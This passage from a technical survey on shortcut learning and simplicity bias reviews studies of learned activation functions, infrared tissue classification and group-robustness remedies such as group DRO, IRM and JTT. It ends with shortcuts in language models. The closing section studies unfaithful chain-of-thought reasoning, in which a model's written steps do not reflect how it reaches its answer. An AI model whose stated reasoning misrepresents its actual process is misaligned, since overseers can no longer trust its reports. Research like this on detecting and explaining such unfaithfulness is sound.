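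This comparison favours the learned function, because the tenfold figure leaves out the work of designing that function on the same task. A second experiment partly addresses this problem. Teney and colleagues learned a separate function on each of 22 algorithmic tasks and tested every function on all 22. These functions averaged 54.0% accuracy across the tasks, compared with 19.9% for ReLU, although 21 of the 22 tasks were new to each function. A function learned on all the tasks together averaged 61.5%.

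### Steering between a digit and a photograph

The fifth setting involved a shortcut. Teney and colleagues used collages of a digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, as Shah and colleagues had done, but with ten labels instead of two. In training, both the digit and the photograph predicted the label. In each of two test sets, only one of them did, and the other was random.

The ReLU network relied entirely on the digit. When only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected by chance. The researchers then learned one activation function to improve accuracy on the photographs and another to do so on the digits. Each made the network rely more on the corresponding half of the collage, although the data and the training algorithm were unchanged. The effect was less clear when house numbers replaced the photographs.

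Like the earlier experiment with coloured digits, this shows that design choices can change which feature a network relies on, but the method does not eliminate shortcut learning. Even with the function learned for photographs, the network recognised them less well than one trained on data where only the photographs were informative. It also came to rely mainly on the digit if training continued long enough, so the result depended on stopping early.

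The procedure also needed validation images in which the digit was random. A developer who has such images knows the shortcut and could use them more directly, for example to refit the last layer as Kirichenko and colleagues did. Teney and colleagues say their findings might lead to new methods but do not claim to offer one.

### One design for many tasks

Transformers handle text, images and speech with much the same design, which suggests that one inductive bias might suit nearly every task. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney and colleagues tested this by learning activation functions for one task and then using them in a transformer trained on another. They trained several transformers in parallel with shared functions so that the functions would not adapt to one set of weights.

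The functions learned for algorithmic tasks rarely transferred, and when they did, it was mostly between closely related tasks, such as adding numbers written forwards and adding them written backwards. On other tasks, many made the transformer perform worse than the standard design. Functions learned for text and computer code transferred much better, but their benefits were smaller. On a collection of simple children's stories, the learned functions changed the accuracy of next-token prediction by between −0.1 and +0.6 percentage points at 10 of 12 model sizes, and by a little over 2 points at the other two. Code benefited somewhat more than English, perhaps because it has more of the systematic structure found in the algorithmic tasks.

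The main comparisons concern accuracy and speed of learning, so these results support the claim that tasks need different biases more directly than the claim that some tasks need greater complexity. They also do not rule out a single design that works for both language and arithmetic. Each function was learned on one narrow task, and the researchers suggest learning functions on several tasks at once.

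### Infrared images of tissue

A simple feature can also keep a network from learning a complex one when both are legitimate. In *Anatomy of a Failure* (2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours in prostate tissue. Pathologists usually stain such tissue with dyes and examine its structure. Infrared imaging instead measures how strongly the tissue absorbs light at chosen wavelengths, which depends on its proteins, fats and other molecules.

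The researchers took both infrared and stained images of the same 51 tissue sections, from 14 patients. They divided the images into 9,639 tiles and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each kind, using 15 random splits of the patients into training and test sets. The infrared images appeared to contain at least as much useful information, but the network trained on them did worse, with a test accuracy of 76.4% compared with 83.9% for stained images. The 95% confidence intervals for the accuracies overlap, but those for AUC (0.830 for infrared and 0.908 for stained) do not.

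Missing information is an unlikely explanation, because a classifier reached 83.2% when trained on imitation stained images that Oh and colleagues had made from the infrared ones with a second network. The number of channels is also an unlikely cause, because compressing the ten infrared channels to three, as in a colour photograph, did not help.

They then removed all spatial detail by averaging each tile into a single set of channel values. This lowered accuracy by more than 20 points on stained images but by less than half a point on infrared images. The infrared network was in effect using the tile's average chemistry and gaining nothing from the arrangement of its cells.

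Oh and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias. The average spectrum is easy to read from the raw input, and it was enough to classify 82.6% of the training tiles. Most examples therefore did little to train the network to use structure, much as in gradient starvation. Their results for single wavelengths fit this account. The more useful a wavelength was by itself, the less the network trained on it responded to fine spatial detail.

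The spectrum still gave 76.0% accuracy on new patients, so it is not a spurious feature. Methods designed to suppress shortcuts are therefore a poor match for the problem, and those the researchers tried closed at most about half of the gap.

The study may favour networks trained on stained images, because experts used those images to label the tiles. The failure is also not universal, since O'Leary and colleagues found that spatial context did help on infrared images of prostate tissue when the training data had a label for each pixel. Oh and colleagues suggest that a network with so many labels can't fit its remaining errors with minor variations on the spectrum, so it has to learn structure.

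### Groups that are harder to learn

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2023) studies a network that has to classify two groups of examples, one easier than the other. The groups are the same size and group membership doesn't predict the label, so neither underrepresentation nor a spurious correlation between group and label can explain a difference in accuracy.

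Their main experiments use CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of many kinds of object. A ResNet-18 found it easy to tell aquatic mammals from flowers and hard to tell medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Bell and Sagun joined the two problems into one, so that the first label covered both aquatic and medium-sized mammals and the second covered both flowers and carnivores. They then compared two gaps:

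amplification = gap in test accuracy after training on both groups together / gap after training on each group separately

A value above 1 means that joint training widened the gap. Across 30 such combinations, amplification was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much smaller convolutional network. A gap of 10 points would grow to about 12 with ResNet-18 and shrink to about 8 with LeNet. The simpler models were inaccurate on both groups, however, so LeNet is not clearly the better choice.

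Bell and Sagun found the same pattern in photographs of people. They trained a ResNet-18 to estimate age from faces in the FairFace dataset, after matching the annotator-labeled racial groups in size and age. The network still did worst on faces labeled Black, and joint training widened the gap in all but one comparison with another group. Adding images until this group was 1.6 times as large as the others narrowed the gap.

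The evidence that a preference for simplicity causes the widening is weaker. If the margins are standard errors, as in the paper's charts, the ResNet-18 figure is only about 1.6 standard errors above 1. Joint training could also widen the gap without favouring the easy group. For example, separate networks might misclassify 5% of the easy group and 25% of the hard one. If the combined task is harder and raises both error rates by a fifth, they become 6% and 30%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 24.

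One of Bell and Sagun's own experiments also counts against the explanation. They added a penalty that pushes the steepness of the network's function towards a chosen target. A low target favours simpler functions and a high target more complex ones. If simplicity bias caused the amplification, low targets should have increased it, but every target they tried reduced it below 1. The study does establish that balanced data do not guarantee equal accuracy and that the size of the gap depends on the model.

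### When more complexity does harm

A function that can change abruptly can also fit chance patterns in the training data. Some networks with learned activation functions reached high accuracy on modular arithmetic tasks and then lost it as training continued. ReLU networks either never learned those tasks or learned them late and kept their accuracy. Teney and colleagues have no explanation for this difference.

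A bias that suits one dataset can reduce accuracy on another, even when the tasks look alike. In the image-regression experiments, the function learned for CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on MNIST from 76.7% to 57.6%. Across the four image datasets, a function learned on one and used on another beat ReLU in only 4 of 12 cases. Three of those were on CIFAR-10, where ReLU had done little better than guessing.

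In the infrared study, Oh and colleagues found that networks given full spatial detail did about 5 points better on the training tiles than networks given only the average spectrum, but no better on new patients, so the more complex patterns they had learned did not generalise. Removing the 5% of training tiles that were hardest to learn raised test accuracy by 2.4 points, which suggests that fitting those tiles had done harm. The researchers expect that a network that no longer relied on the spectrum might overfit fine texture instead.

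Favouring complexity also does not necessarily favour the core feature. In the collages, it helps only if the photograph is the core feature. If the digit were, the same change would move the network towards the photograph, which would then be spurious. The most complex rule in the X-ray example was also spurious, because it relied on traces of the hospital.

### Predicting the right amount before training

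Teney and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can tell before training how well a network design suits a dataset. They chose tasks involving regression, tabular data, shortcuts and arithmetic because they expected a preference for simplicity to be harmful there, and their results matched that expectation. However, networks were already known to perform poorly in these areas, so the prediction relied partly on earlier training results. Knowing that a dataset was tabular was also not enough to predict the best complexity, which varied widely among the 16 datasets. Nor can complexity values measured on one dataset be applied directly to another, because total variation depends on how far apart a dataset's examples are.

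Bell and Sagun tried to predict difficulty from the data alone. For each pair of CIFAR-100 classes, they measured how different the average images were and compared this with how well ten models told the classes apart. The measure accounted for only about 6% of the variation. A less crude measure might explain more, but the models also disagreed about which pairs were hardest. Their rankings were positively correlated, in some cases only weakly, so difficulty depends on both the data and the model.

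When the data is of a familiar kind, a developer can often try several settings and keep the one that does best on held-out examples, instead of predicting which will work. Tuning the single constant in the tanh networks worked this way. But held-out examples of the same kind can't reveal a shortcut, so the collage experiment needed images in which the digit was random. Similarly, Teney and colleagues trained transformers to copy sequences of up to 10 tokens and wanted them to copy longer ones, so they chose the activation functions using sequences of up to 15. This improved accuracy on sequences of 16 to 20 tokens, though the networks still did not copy them reliably.

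## Remedies, and what each one assumes

Suppose two people have the "100%" version of Waterbirds, in which every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. One wants a program that recognises birds, while the other wants one that recognises landscapes and reads the two labels as "water" and "land". If they run the same training algorithm, they get the same model, apart from random variation. A puffin in a forest is a waterbird on land, so the two people want different labels for it, and the model will be wrong for one of them.

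Therefore, no algorithm can reliably remove a perfect shortcut using the training data alone. The two rules give the same answer on every input that the training distribution can produce, so no measure of those answers can distinguish them. An algorithm can still prefer one rule, but a preference that helps the first person harms the second.

A shortcut that fails on some examples is only a little easier to rule out. In the "95%" version, 240 images contradict the background rule, but a person who wants to classify landscapes can dismiss them as labeling errors. Someone has to decide that these exceptions matter, so every remedy adds either information about the examples or an assumption about how the core feature differs from the spurious one.

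### Labels for the groups

The most direct remedy is to tell the algorithm which group each training example belongs to. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested in the paper that introduced Waterbirds, replaces the average loss with the loss on the worst group:

minimise the maximum, over groups g, of the average loss on group g

If new data mix the same groups in different proportions, the expected loss can't exceed that of the worst group. A low worst-group loss therefore protects against any change in the proportions, as long as the distribution of images within each group stays the same.

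The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. It then updates the model in proportion to the group's weight, so groups with high losses gain more influence. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

Group DRO can fail when the network is large enough to fit every training image. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the same solution minimises both the average loss and the worst group's loss. With standard settings, group DRO scored 41.1% on CelebA's worst group, the same as ordinary training. On Waterbirds' worst group, it scored 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training.

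Sagawa and colleagues then raised the penalty on large weights to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its usual strength, so the networks could no longer fit all the training data. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Under ordinary training with the same penalties, worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3% and 37.8%, because a network that has to make some errors can keep its average loss low by making them on the rare groups.

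They also added a term C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant, because networks overfit small groups more. The term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5%.

The table compares worst-group accuracy after a wider search for good settings. "Equal sampling" means ordinary training that draws from every group equally often.

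| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets but none on MultiNLI, where the network apparently favored the rare group and did worse on the others. Group DRO lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.0% to 93.5%.

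All of this requires someone to know the shortcut and label every training example for it. Each additional yes-or-no spurious feature doubles the number of groups. With two labels and ten such features there are 2,048 groups, many of them probably empty. An empty group has no training loss to reduce, so group DRO can't help with the "100%" version of Waterbirds either.

### Data from several environments

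A developer who does not know what the shortcut is may still know where each example came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes using this information. If 80% of cows stand on grass in photographs from one country and 90% in those from another, the change suggests that grass is a spurious feature. The paper points out that the common practice of shuffling data destroys this evidence. For example, the handwritten digits behind MNIST came from different writers working under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures.

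The first example has a quantity Y, its cause X₁ and its effect X₂. Y equals X₁ plus noise, where X₁ and the noise each have variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The value of σ² differs between two environments. The table shows the best weights for predicting Y.

| σ² | Weight on X₁ when used alone | Weights on X₁ and X₂ when used together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 and 0.91 |
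| 20 | 1 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Ordinary regression relies mostly on the effect, which predicts Y more precisely than the cause does in both environments. But the best weights for the cause and effect together differ between the environments, while the best weight for the cause alone is 1 in both.

Minimising the loss in the worst environment doesn't solve this problem. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under technical conditions, the solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses, and any such average in this example favours the effect. Group DRO avoids this problem on Waterbirds only because its groups separate the images where the shortcut works from those where it fails.

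Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead looks for an internal representation of the input on which one and the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. That is hard to compute, so the practical version, IRMv1, minimises

Σ R_e(f) + λ × Σ (slope of R_e(w × f) at w = 1)²

Here f is the model's output, R_e is its average loss in environment e, and both sums run over the environments. The slope is zero if multiplying all the outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss in that environment. The penalty therefore applies when the model is too confident or not confident enough in some environment.

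Colored MNIST, the test on which spectral decoupling did surprisingly well, comes from this paper. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. A rule based only on colour should therefore give scores of ±1.39 in the first and ±2.20 in the second, while a rule based on shape should give ±1.10 in both. When the researchers reversed the colours, an ordinary network was 17.1% accurate and the IRM network 66.9%. A network that saw only grey images reached 73.0%, and the highest accuracy possible from shape alone is 75%. IRM could prefer shape because it had the environment labels. In the pooled data, colour is the better predictor.

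Later work found serious gaps between the idea and the method. The original theorem for linear models requires more than d − r + d/r environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation, roughly the number of independent quantities it keeps. With 100 inputs and a rank of 10, it requires more than 100 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call this pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

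Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, find an exact threshold for linear problems under a different model of the data. IRM succeeds if there are more environments than dimensions of environment-dependent features. Otherwise it relies on those features, and a rule that uses only those features can even have a lower training loss than the best rule that ignores them.

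Their result for non-linear models is more damaging. They construct a predictor that almost minimises the penalised objective and behaves almost identically to the best invariant rule in the training environments. In a sufficiently different environment, it gives the same answers as ordinary training on nearly all inputs, and its accuracy is close to zero if the correlations reverse. The theorem assumes unlimited data from each environment, so more examples from the same environments would not help. It doesn't show that training finds such a predictor, but because one exists, a low value of the objective doesn't guarantee good accuracy on unfamiliar data.

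Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that IRM can fail in a much simpler setting. They reduced Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no inputs, shape and colour. Shape predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, while colour did so 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. When they reversed the colours for the test, the loss (half the squared error) was 0.18 for truly invariant prediction, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the linear form of IRM, which IRMv1 approximates.

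This happens because the linear form checks only one number per environment, which shows whether rescaling all the outputs would help. True invariance requires that each output value mean the same thing in every environment. A rule can pass the weaker check while relying on colour more than a rule learned by ordinary training does, and adding any number of environments of this kind doesn't prevent this. The three rules differ in confidence but have the same accuracy, because they all follow the shape when it conflicts with the colour.

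Kamath and colleagues also cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which ordinary training, with up-to-date networks and data augmentation, did as well as specialised methods designed to handle data from new environments. IRM is still a useful account of what a learner can infer from several sources of data, but the evidence that it works as a training method is weak.

### Treating early mistakes as informative

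Another set of methods assumes that networks learn the spurious feature first. If they do, most of the examples that a partly trained network gets wrong should be minority examples, so the methods can find these without anyone labeling them.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) propose a two-step method, JTT, in *Just Train Twice*. They train an ordinary network for a short time and list the training examples it misclassifies. They then train a second network on all the data, repeating each listed example several times.

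If the first network classified every image by its background, its errors on the "95%" version of Waterbirds would be the 240 images whose background doesn't match the bird. Repeating each of them 19 times would leave almost no correlation between background and label, with 3,496 landbirds on water against 3,498 on land, and 1,064 waterbirds on land against 1,057 on water.

Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. It also outperformed Learning from Failure, an earlier method that trains its two networks simultaneously and keeps reweighting the examples. Liu and colleagues suggest that this continual reweighting makes training unstable.

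The method depends on stopping the first network at the right time. A large network trained for long enough makes no training errors, which leaves the list empty. The list also doesn't help when the shortcut works on every training example, because there is no minority to find.

Mislabeled examples are a further problem. Suppose someone had randomly swapped 5% of the Waterbirds labels and the first network still followed the background. Its errors would include about 228 correctly labeled minority images and about 228 mislabeled majority images. Nothing in those errors distinguishes informative exceptions from mistakes, so the second network would repeatedly train on landbirds on land with the label "waterbird". Mislabeled minority images would not be among the errors, because their swapped labels agree with the background.

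Yang and Dziugaite (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, give this approach some theoretical support. They prove that, early in training, the network's outputs can be used to separate examples with the spurious feature from the rest. If that feature is much stronger than its noise, it almost entirely determines the outputs for most examples. Their method, Spare, uses this separation to decide how often to sample each example. In the best cases they report, its worst-group accuracy is 21.1% higher than that of other leading methods and its training is 12 times as fast.

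A single score for each example mixes two kinds of hardness. An image may have a high loss because its background is misleading or because its bird is unusual. Fazla and Hashemi therefore train two networks and score each example twice.

The first network is deliberately biased. After each pass through the data, an example with loss ℓ receives the weight

e^(−ℓ / median loss)

An example with a loss near zero keeps a weight of about 1, one with the median loss gets 0.37, and one with ten times the median loss gets less than 0.0001. Training therefore concentrates on the examples that are already easy. The researchers then freeze this network and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second network's output scores, so the second network only has to learn what the first one lacks. Each example gets two scores, which are its average losses over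 the training of each network.

The method uses the scores to choose a small part of the data, then trains an ordinary network on that part. It first takes examples that were hard for the biased network, then fills any remaining places from the rest according to their second score. A tenth of the Waterbirds training set is about 480 images, so if the first step found all 240 exceptions and nothing else, they would make up half of the selection. Training on a tenth of the data chosen this way gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training on all of it with the two labels balanced.

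Their experiments also show that hardness can be a poor guide to group membership. They kept only the tenth of the examples with the highest EL2N score, which measures how far a network's early predictions are from the label. On Waterbirds this gave 88.1%, compared with 62.2% for a random tenth. On UrbanCars-B, a version of the UrbanCars images, it gave 28.5%, compared with 51.1% for a random tenth. The same ranking can therefore help on one dataset and hurt on another. JTT is less exposed to this danger because it keeps the easy examples.

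### Assuming that the intended rule is not the simplest

The remaining methods assume that the simplest feature is the wrong one, or at least that the learner should not rely on it alone. They can in principle address a perfect shortcut, because they don't need counterexamples.

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney et al., 2022) proposes training several models at once, with a penalty when two models respond to the same small changes in the input. The models then have to fit the same labels in different ways.

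We can see the effect in the earlier two-weight model, where the core feature has size 1 and the spurious feature has size 2. When the two features always agree in training, a single model ends up with the weights (0.2, 0.4), core weight first. If we instead require two models, each with a margin of 1 and with input gradients at right angles to each other, the pair with the smallest total squared weights is (0.6, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6).

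| Weights | Margin in training | Margin with the spurious feature reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Single model: (0.2, 0.4) | 1 | −0.6 |
| First of the pair: (0.6, 0.2) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Second of the pair: (−0.2, 0.6) | 1 | −1.4 |
| Average of the pair: (0.2, 0.4) | 1 | −0.6 |

The first model of the pair is right even when the spurious feature is reversed, unlike the original single model, so the search has found a usable rule without any counterexamples. But the two models have equal margins on the training data and equally large weights, so nothing available in training identifies the better one. Averaging them brings back the original model. To choose between them, the developer needs a few examples on which they disagree, or a person who can look at which features each model uses.

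Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, apply a similar idea after training, when a model meets new images without labels. A common way to adapt the model is to make its predictions more confident by reducing their entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Many different adjustments do this equally well. They ran one such method, DeYO, five times on blurred photographs with different random seeds. The final entropy was always between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Choosing the run with the lowest entropy would have given an accuracy of only 34.6%.

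They instead adapt several copies of the model at once, changing only its normalisation layers, and average the copies' predictions. The objective is

average entropy loss of the copies + λ × average of gᵢ · gⱼ over pairs of copies

where gᵢ is the gradient of copy i's loss with respect to the input. The second term is large when two copies respond to the same changes. (The paper prints this term with a minus sign, which would reward similarity, but the text describes a penalty.) Other versions push apart the copies' predictions or their weights.

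Shamsi and colleagues report gains of 3–4% on mixtures of image corruptions and 2–3% when the model adapts to one image at a time. Much of the second gain may not come from enforced diversity, because just averaging several copies of a vision transformer improved on DeYO by 2.23%. These main tests involve blur, noise and changes in label frequency, so they are only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

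Two other methods discourage the simple feature directly. Vasudeva and colleagues (2023) first train a simple model, then train the final model with a penalty on the information its predictions share with the simple model's, given the label. The feature sieve of Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) works inside a single network. It trains a small auxiliary network to predict the label from an early layer, then alters that layer so that the prediction fails. This removes easily computed features from the early layers and leaves the later layers to learn other features.

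### When the simple feature is the core feature

These methods do harm if the simple feature is the one the developer wants. Suppose a simple core feature is right 95% of the time everywhere, a complex spurious feature is right 90% of the time in training, and their errors are independent. The best combination of the two in training gives the core feature a score of ±log 19, or ±2.94, and the spurious one ±log 9, or ±2.20. The core feature's larger score determines the prediction whenever the two disagree, so the combination remains 95% accurate even if the spurious feature becomes useless.

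Suppose we train a biased model that learns only the simple feature, freeze it, and train a second model to supply what is missing, as Fazla and Hashemi do to score their examples. The second model learns exactly the ±2.20 that belongs to the complex feature, which is spurious here. Used alone as the classifier, it relies on that feature, which did not affect the answers before the remedy. It scores 90% on familiar data, 50% when the spurious feature becomes random and 10% when it reverses.

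A strong enough penalty on agreement with a simple model has the same result. Once the label is known, the complex feature's errors carry no information about the simple feature's, so a model that uses only the complex feature avoids the penalty, while any model that uses the simple feature, which is the core one here, incurs it.

Simple features are legitimate in some real data too, such as the average spectrum in the infrared images of prostate tissue.

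If the simple feature might be useful, training a diverse set of models is safer than suppressing that feature, because one of the models can still use it. However, someone must still decide whether to rely on the feature when they select a model.

### Recent comparisons and the value of group labels

Accuracy figures from before 2025 overstate the advantage of many remedies over ordinary training, because ordinary training has since improved. Sagawa and colleagues' tuned baseline scored 63.7% on the worst group of Waterbirds in 2019. Fazla and Hashemi's baseline, which balances the two labels but uses no group labels, scores 81.2%. JTT's published figure of 86.0% is 22.3 points above the first baseline but only 4.8 points above the second.

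Their 2026 comparison includes several of the methods described above. The table gives worst-group accuracy and shows where each method uses group labels. This version of Colored MNIST has a correlation of 99.5%, much stronger than in the original. MetaShift is a collection of photographs used to test changes of context.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
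|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, labels balanced | None | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Ordinary, groups balanced | Training and validation | 90.0% | 81.5% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 58.7% | 74.1% | 71.3% |
| Last-layer refitting | Validation | 92.1% | 74.2% | 75.2% | 77.5% |
| JTT | Validation | 86.0% | 74.0% | – | – |
| Fazla and Hashemi | None | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

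In Fazla and Hashemi's own comparison, their method does best or nearly best on every dataset. For Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, they copied most of the competing scores from other papers, whose networks and settings may differ. They ran the competing methods themselves on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B, so those comparisons are more informative. The differences on MetaShift are about as large as the variation between runs, so their method clearly leads only on UrbanCars-B.

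Group DRO helps less here than in its original tests. It improves on label-balanced training by less than a point on MetaShift and by about five points on UrbanCars-B, although it has a group label for every training image. On Colored MNIST it gains only two points, and a network trained on balanced groups does far better.

A simple use of the same information works well on some datasets. Fazla and Hashemi also applied ordinary training to a random tenth of the data, selected so that the groups were balanced. This reached 92.7% on Waterbirds and 84.0% on UrbanCars-B, about the same as their own method, but only 70.1% on MetaShift, slightly worse than training on all the data. The harm from discarding data can therefore outweigh the benefit of balancing the groups.

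Many methods advertised as needing no group labels still use them in validation to choose settings. Liu and colleagues tune JTT's stopping time, number of repetitions and regularisation strength by worst-group accuracy on a small labeled set, and they call these labels essential. Ordinary training is JTT with each listed example appearing only once, and JTT usually lowers average accuracy, so a developer who chose settings by average accuracy would tend to end up back at ordinary training.

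In the 2026 table, two older methods that use no group labels, EIIL and GEORGE, score 77.2% and 76.2% on Waterbirds, both below label-balanced ordinary training. Most methods that use validation labels score between 86% and 92%, although Learning from Failure scores only 75.2%. The gap reflects more than model selection, because the methods differ in other ways and last-layer refitting trains on the labeled images. On Colored MNIST, EIIL and GEORGE do about as well as the rest.

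A small validation set also makes it hard for a developer to choose between models with similar worst-group accuracy. With 50 images from the worst group, an accuracy of 86% has a standard error of about 5 points, nearly as large as the gap between JTT and the best method in the Waterbirds column.

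## Shortcuts in language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers and small networks that give each input a single label. A language model predicts text one token at a time and can write out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can find shortcuts in more places, including the steps it has already written.

The best-known early case is word overlap. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested models that judge whether one sentence implies another. The models had trained on MultiNLI, where a second sentence made up entirely of words from the first usually follows from it. The researchers wrote pairs that break this pattern, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". BERT did well on ordinary MultiNLI questions but scored far below chance on pairs like this one, where the second sentence doesn't follow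 from the first. It did much better after the researchers added similar pairs to its training data. Word overlap was an imperfect shortcut with too few counterexamples, much like the background in the "95%" version of Waterbirds.

### Reading the whole trace or only the subproblem

In chain of thought, a language model reasons in steps and usually reads everything it has written so far. Yang and colleagues tested whether this extra text makes shortcuts more likely. Their task is to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. For add(sum_of_squares(2, 3), double(4)), the sum of squares is 13, which becomes 3. Doubling 4 gives 8, and adding 3 and 8 gives 11, which becomes 1. Each function opens a subproblem, which may open others before it returns a value. The trace, or full record, of this small calculation is 100 tokens long.

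The researchers trained two six-layer transformers, each with roughly 10 million parameters, on the same expressions. One processes the whole trace, while the other, a recursive model, starts a new context for each subproblem and passes only the answer back. For the recursive model, the 100-token trace becomes 11 separate training examples.

On familiar data, the theory predicts little difference between the recursive and full-trace models. A transformer that reads the whole trace can identify the part for the current subproblem and apply the same rule as the recursive model. Yang and colleagues prove that this takes a fixed number of extra layers and multiplies the number of parameters by at most a constant, so the Occam bound worsens only modestly. In the experiment, the recursive model needed fewer expressions to become accurate, but the full-trace model caught up.

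They then trained both models only on traces of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones.

| Trace length, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Recursive model | Full-trace model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Guessing a digit at random would be right 10% of the time. The full-trace model also got worse on expressions nested more deeply than those in training, but more gradually.

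Shortcuts may not explain all of this collapse. Both models learn a separate set of numbers for each position in their context, and the full-trace model had no training on positions far beyond the 595-token limit. It might have failed there even if it had learned the intended rule. The recursive model mostly avoids this problem because a long trace consists of many short subproblems. Its accuracy fell partly because some subproblems took up more than 115 tokens, the most it had seen in training. Without those cases, its accuracy on the longest traces was 85.0% instead of 76.4%.

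### Why a shorter rule has to depend on the context

A theorem in the same paper shows when a full-trace learner must be using text from outside the subproblem. Suppose the right next token depends only on the current subproblem, and let L be the length of the shortest rule that gets every training prediction right from the subproblem alone. Any rule shorter than L that gets every training prediction right from the whole trace must get at least one of them wrong when given only the subproblem.

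The proof is by contradiction. Suppose removing the surrounding text never changed the short rule's answer. The rule would then get every training case right from the subproblem alone. But L is the length of the shortest rule that can do this, and the short rule is shorter than L.

The theorem guarantees only that the model will fail at least once, so it can't be used to predict how often the model will be wrong. The researchers also did not measure the description lengths of the rules their transformers learned. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In their counterexample, a rule that reads only the subproblem takes 1 bit, but a full-trace rule with the same behaviour takes 3 bits because the learner's code needs extra bits to ignore the rest of the trace. The learner therefore chooses a 2-bit rule that depends on the surrounding text, even though that rule is longer than L.

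A footnote to the theorem suggests a partial remedy, which is to include every subproblem on its own in the training data. Any rule that fits the data must then solve the subproblems correctly without the surrounding text, so it can't be shorter than L. But the learner might still choose a rule that goes wrong in some other context.

### Which shortcut the model copied

Yang and colleagues also planted six shortcuts, because a low score doesn't show what a model learned. Each shortcut was a signal elsewhere in the trace that always agreed with the answer during training and that the recursive model had no access to. At test time, they broke the link between signal and answer but kept the task's format the same. The table gives the results of those tests.

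| Planted signal | Recursive accuracy | Full-trace accuracy | Full-trace answers that match the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value returned by a deeply nested subproblem | 87.3% | 7.0% | 92.7% |
| Number in a hidden intermediate step | 86.0% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| Combination of distant returned values | 95.7% | 10.3% | 88.0% |
| Combination of returned values near the answer | 99.7% | 1.0% | 79.7% |
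| Combination weighted by position | 97.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% |
| Whether the answer falls at an odd or even position | 99.7% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

The full-trace model had scored at least 99.7% on familiar data in every case. When the signal was a returned value, nearly all its mistakes were copies of that value. In the last row, the two full-trace figures add up to 100%, as they must if only two answers are possible. The informative result there is the accuracy, which was far below the 50% expected from guessing.

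These tests are better evidence of shortcut learning than the length test because the wrong answers follow a specific rule. But they all use perfect shortcuts, artificial expressions and small networks trained from scratch.

The recursive model did well because its designers knew what context they could safely hide from it. Special tokens mark where each subproblem begins and ends, and the program that produced the traces used nothing outside the subproblem. Ordinary text has no such markers, and the meaning of "she" in one paragraph may depend on a name several pages earlier. A model without access to the name can't learn the right rule, but if the designer hides too little, the shortcut stays available. Isolation also doesn't remove shortcuts within a subproblem, and its guarantee covers only subproblems that appeared in training.

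Yang and colleagues note that many current language-model systems already give subtasks separate contexts. Their experiments isolated contexts during training, so they don't show that isolating the context after training would correct a model that had already learned to rely on it.

### Skipping the written steps

A model can also write out correct steps without using them. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, cite a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that a model's written reasoning can depend on cues in the prompt or the order of multiple-choice options. To study how this might arise, they trained three-layer transformers on two million short calculations of the form

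a × b − c → d − c → o

where d is the product of a and b, o is the answer, and all arithmetic is modulo 97. After writing the middle expression, a model can get the answer from it with one operation, or go back to the original expression and do two.

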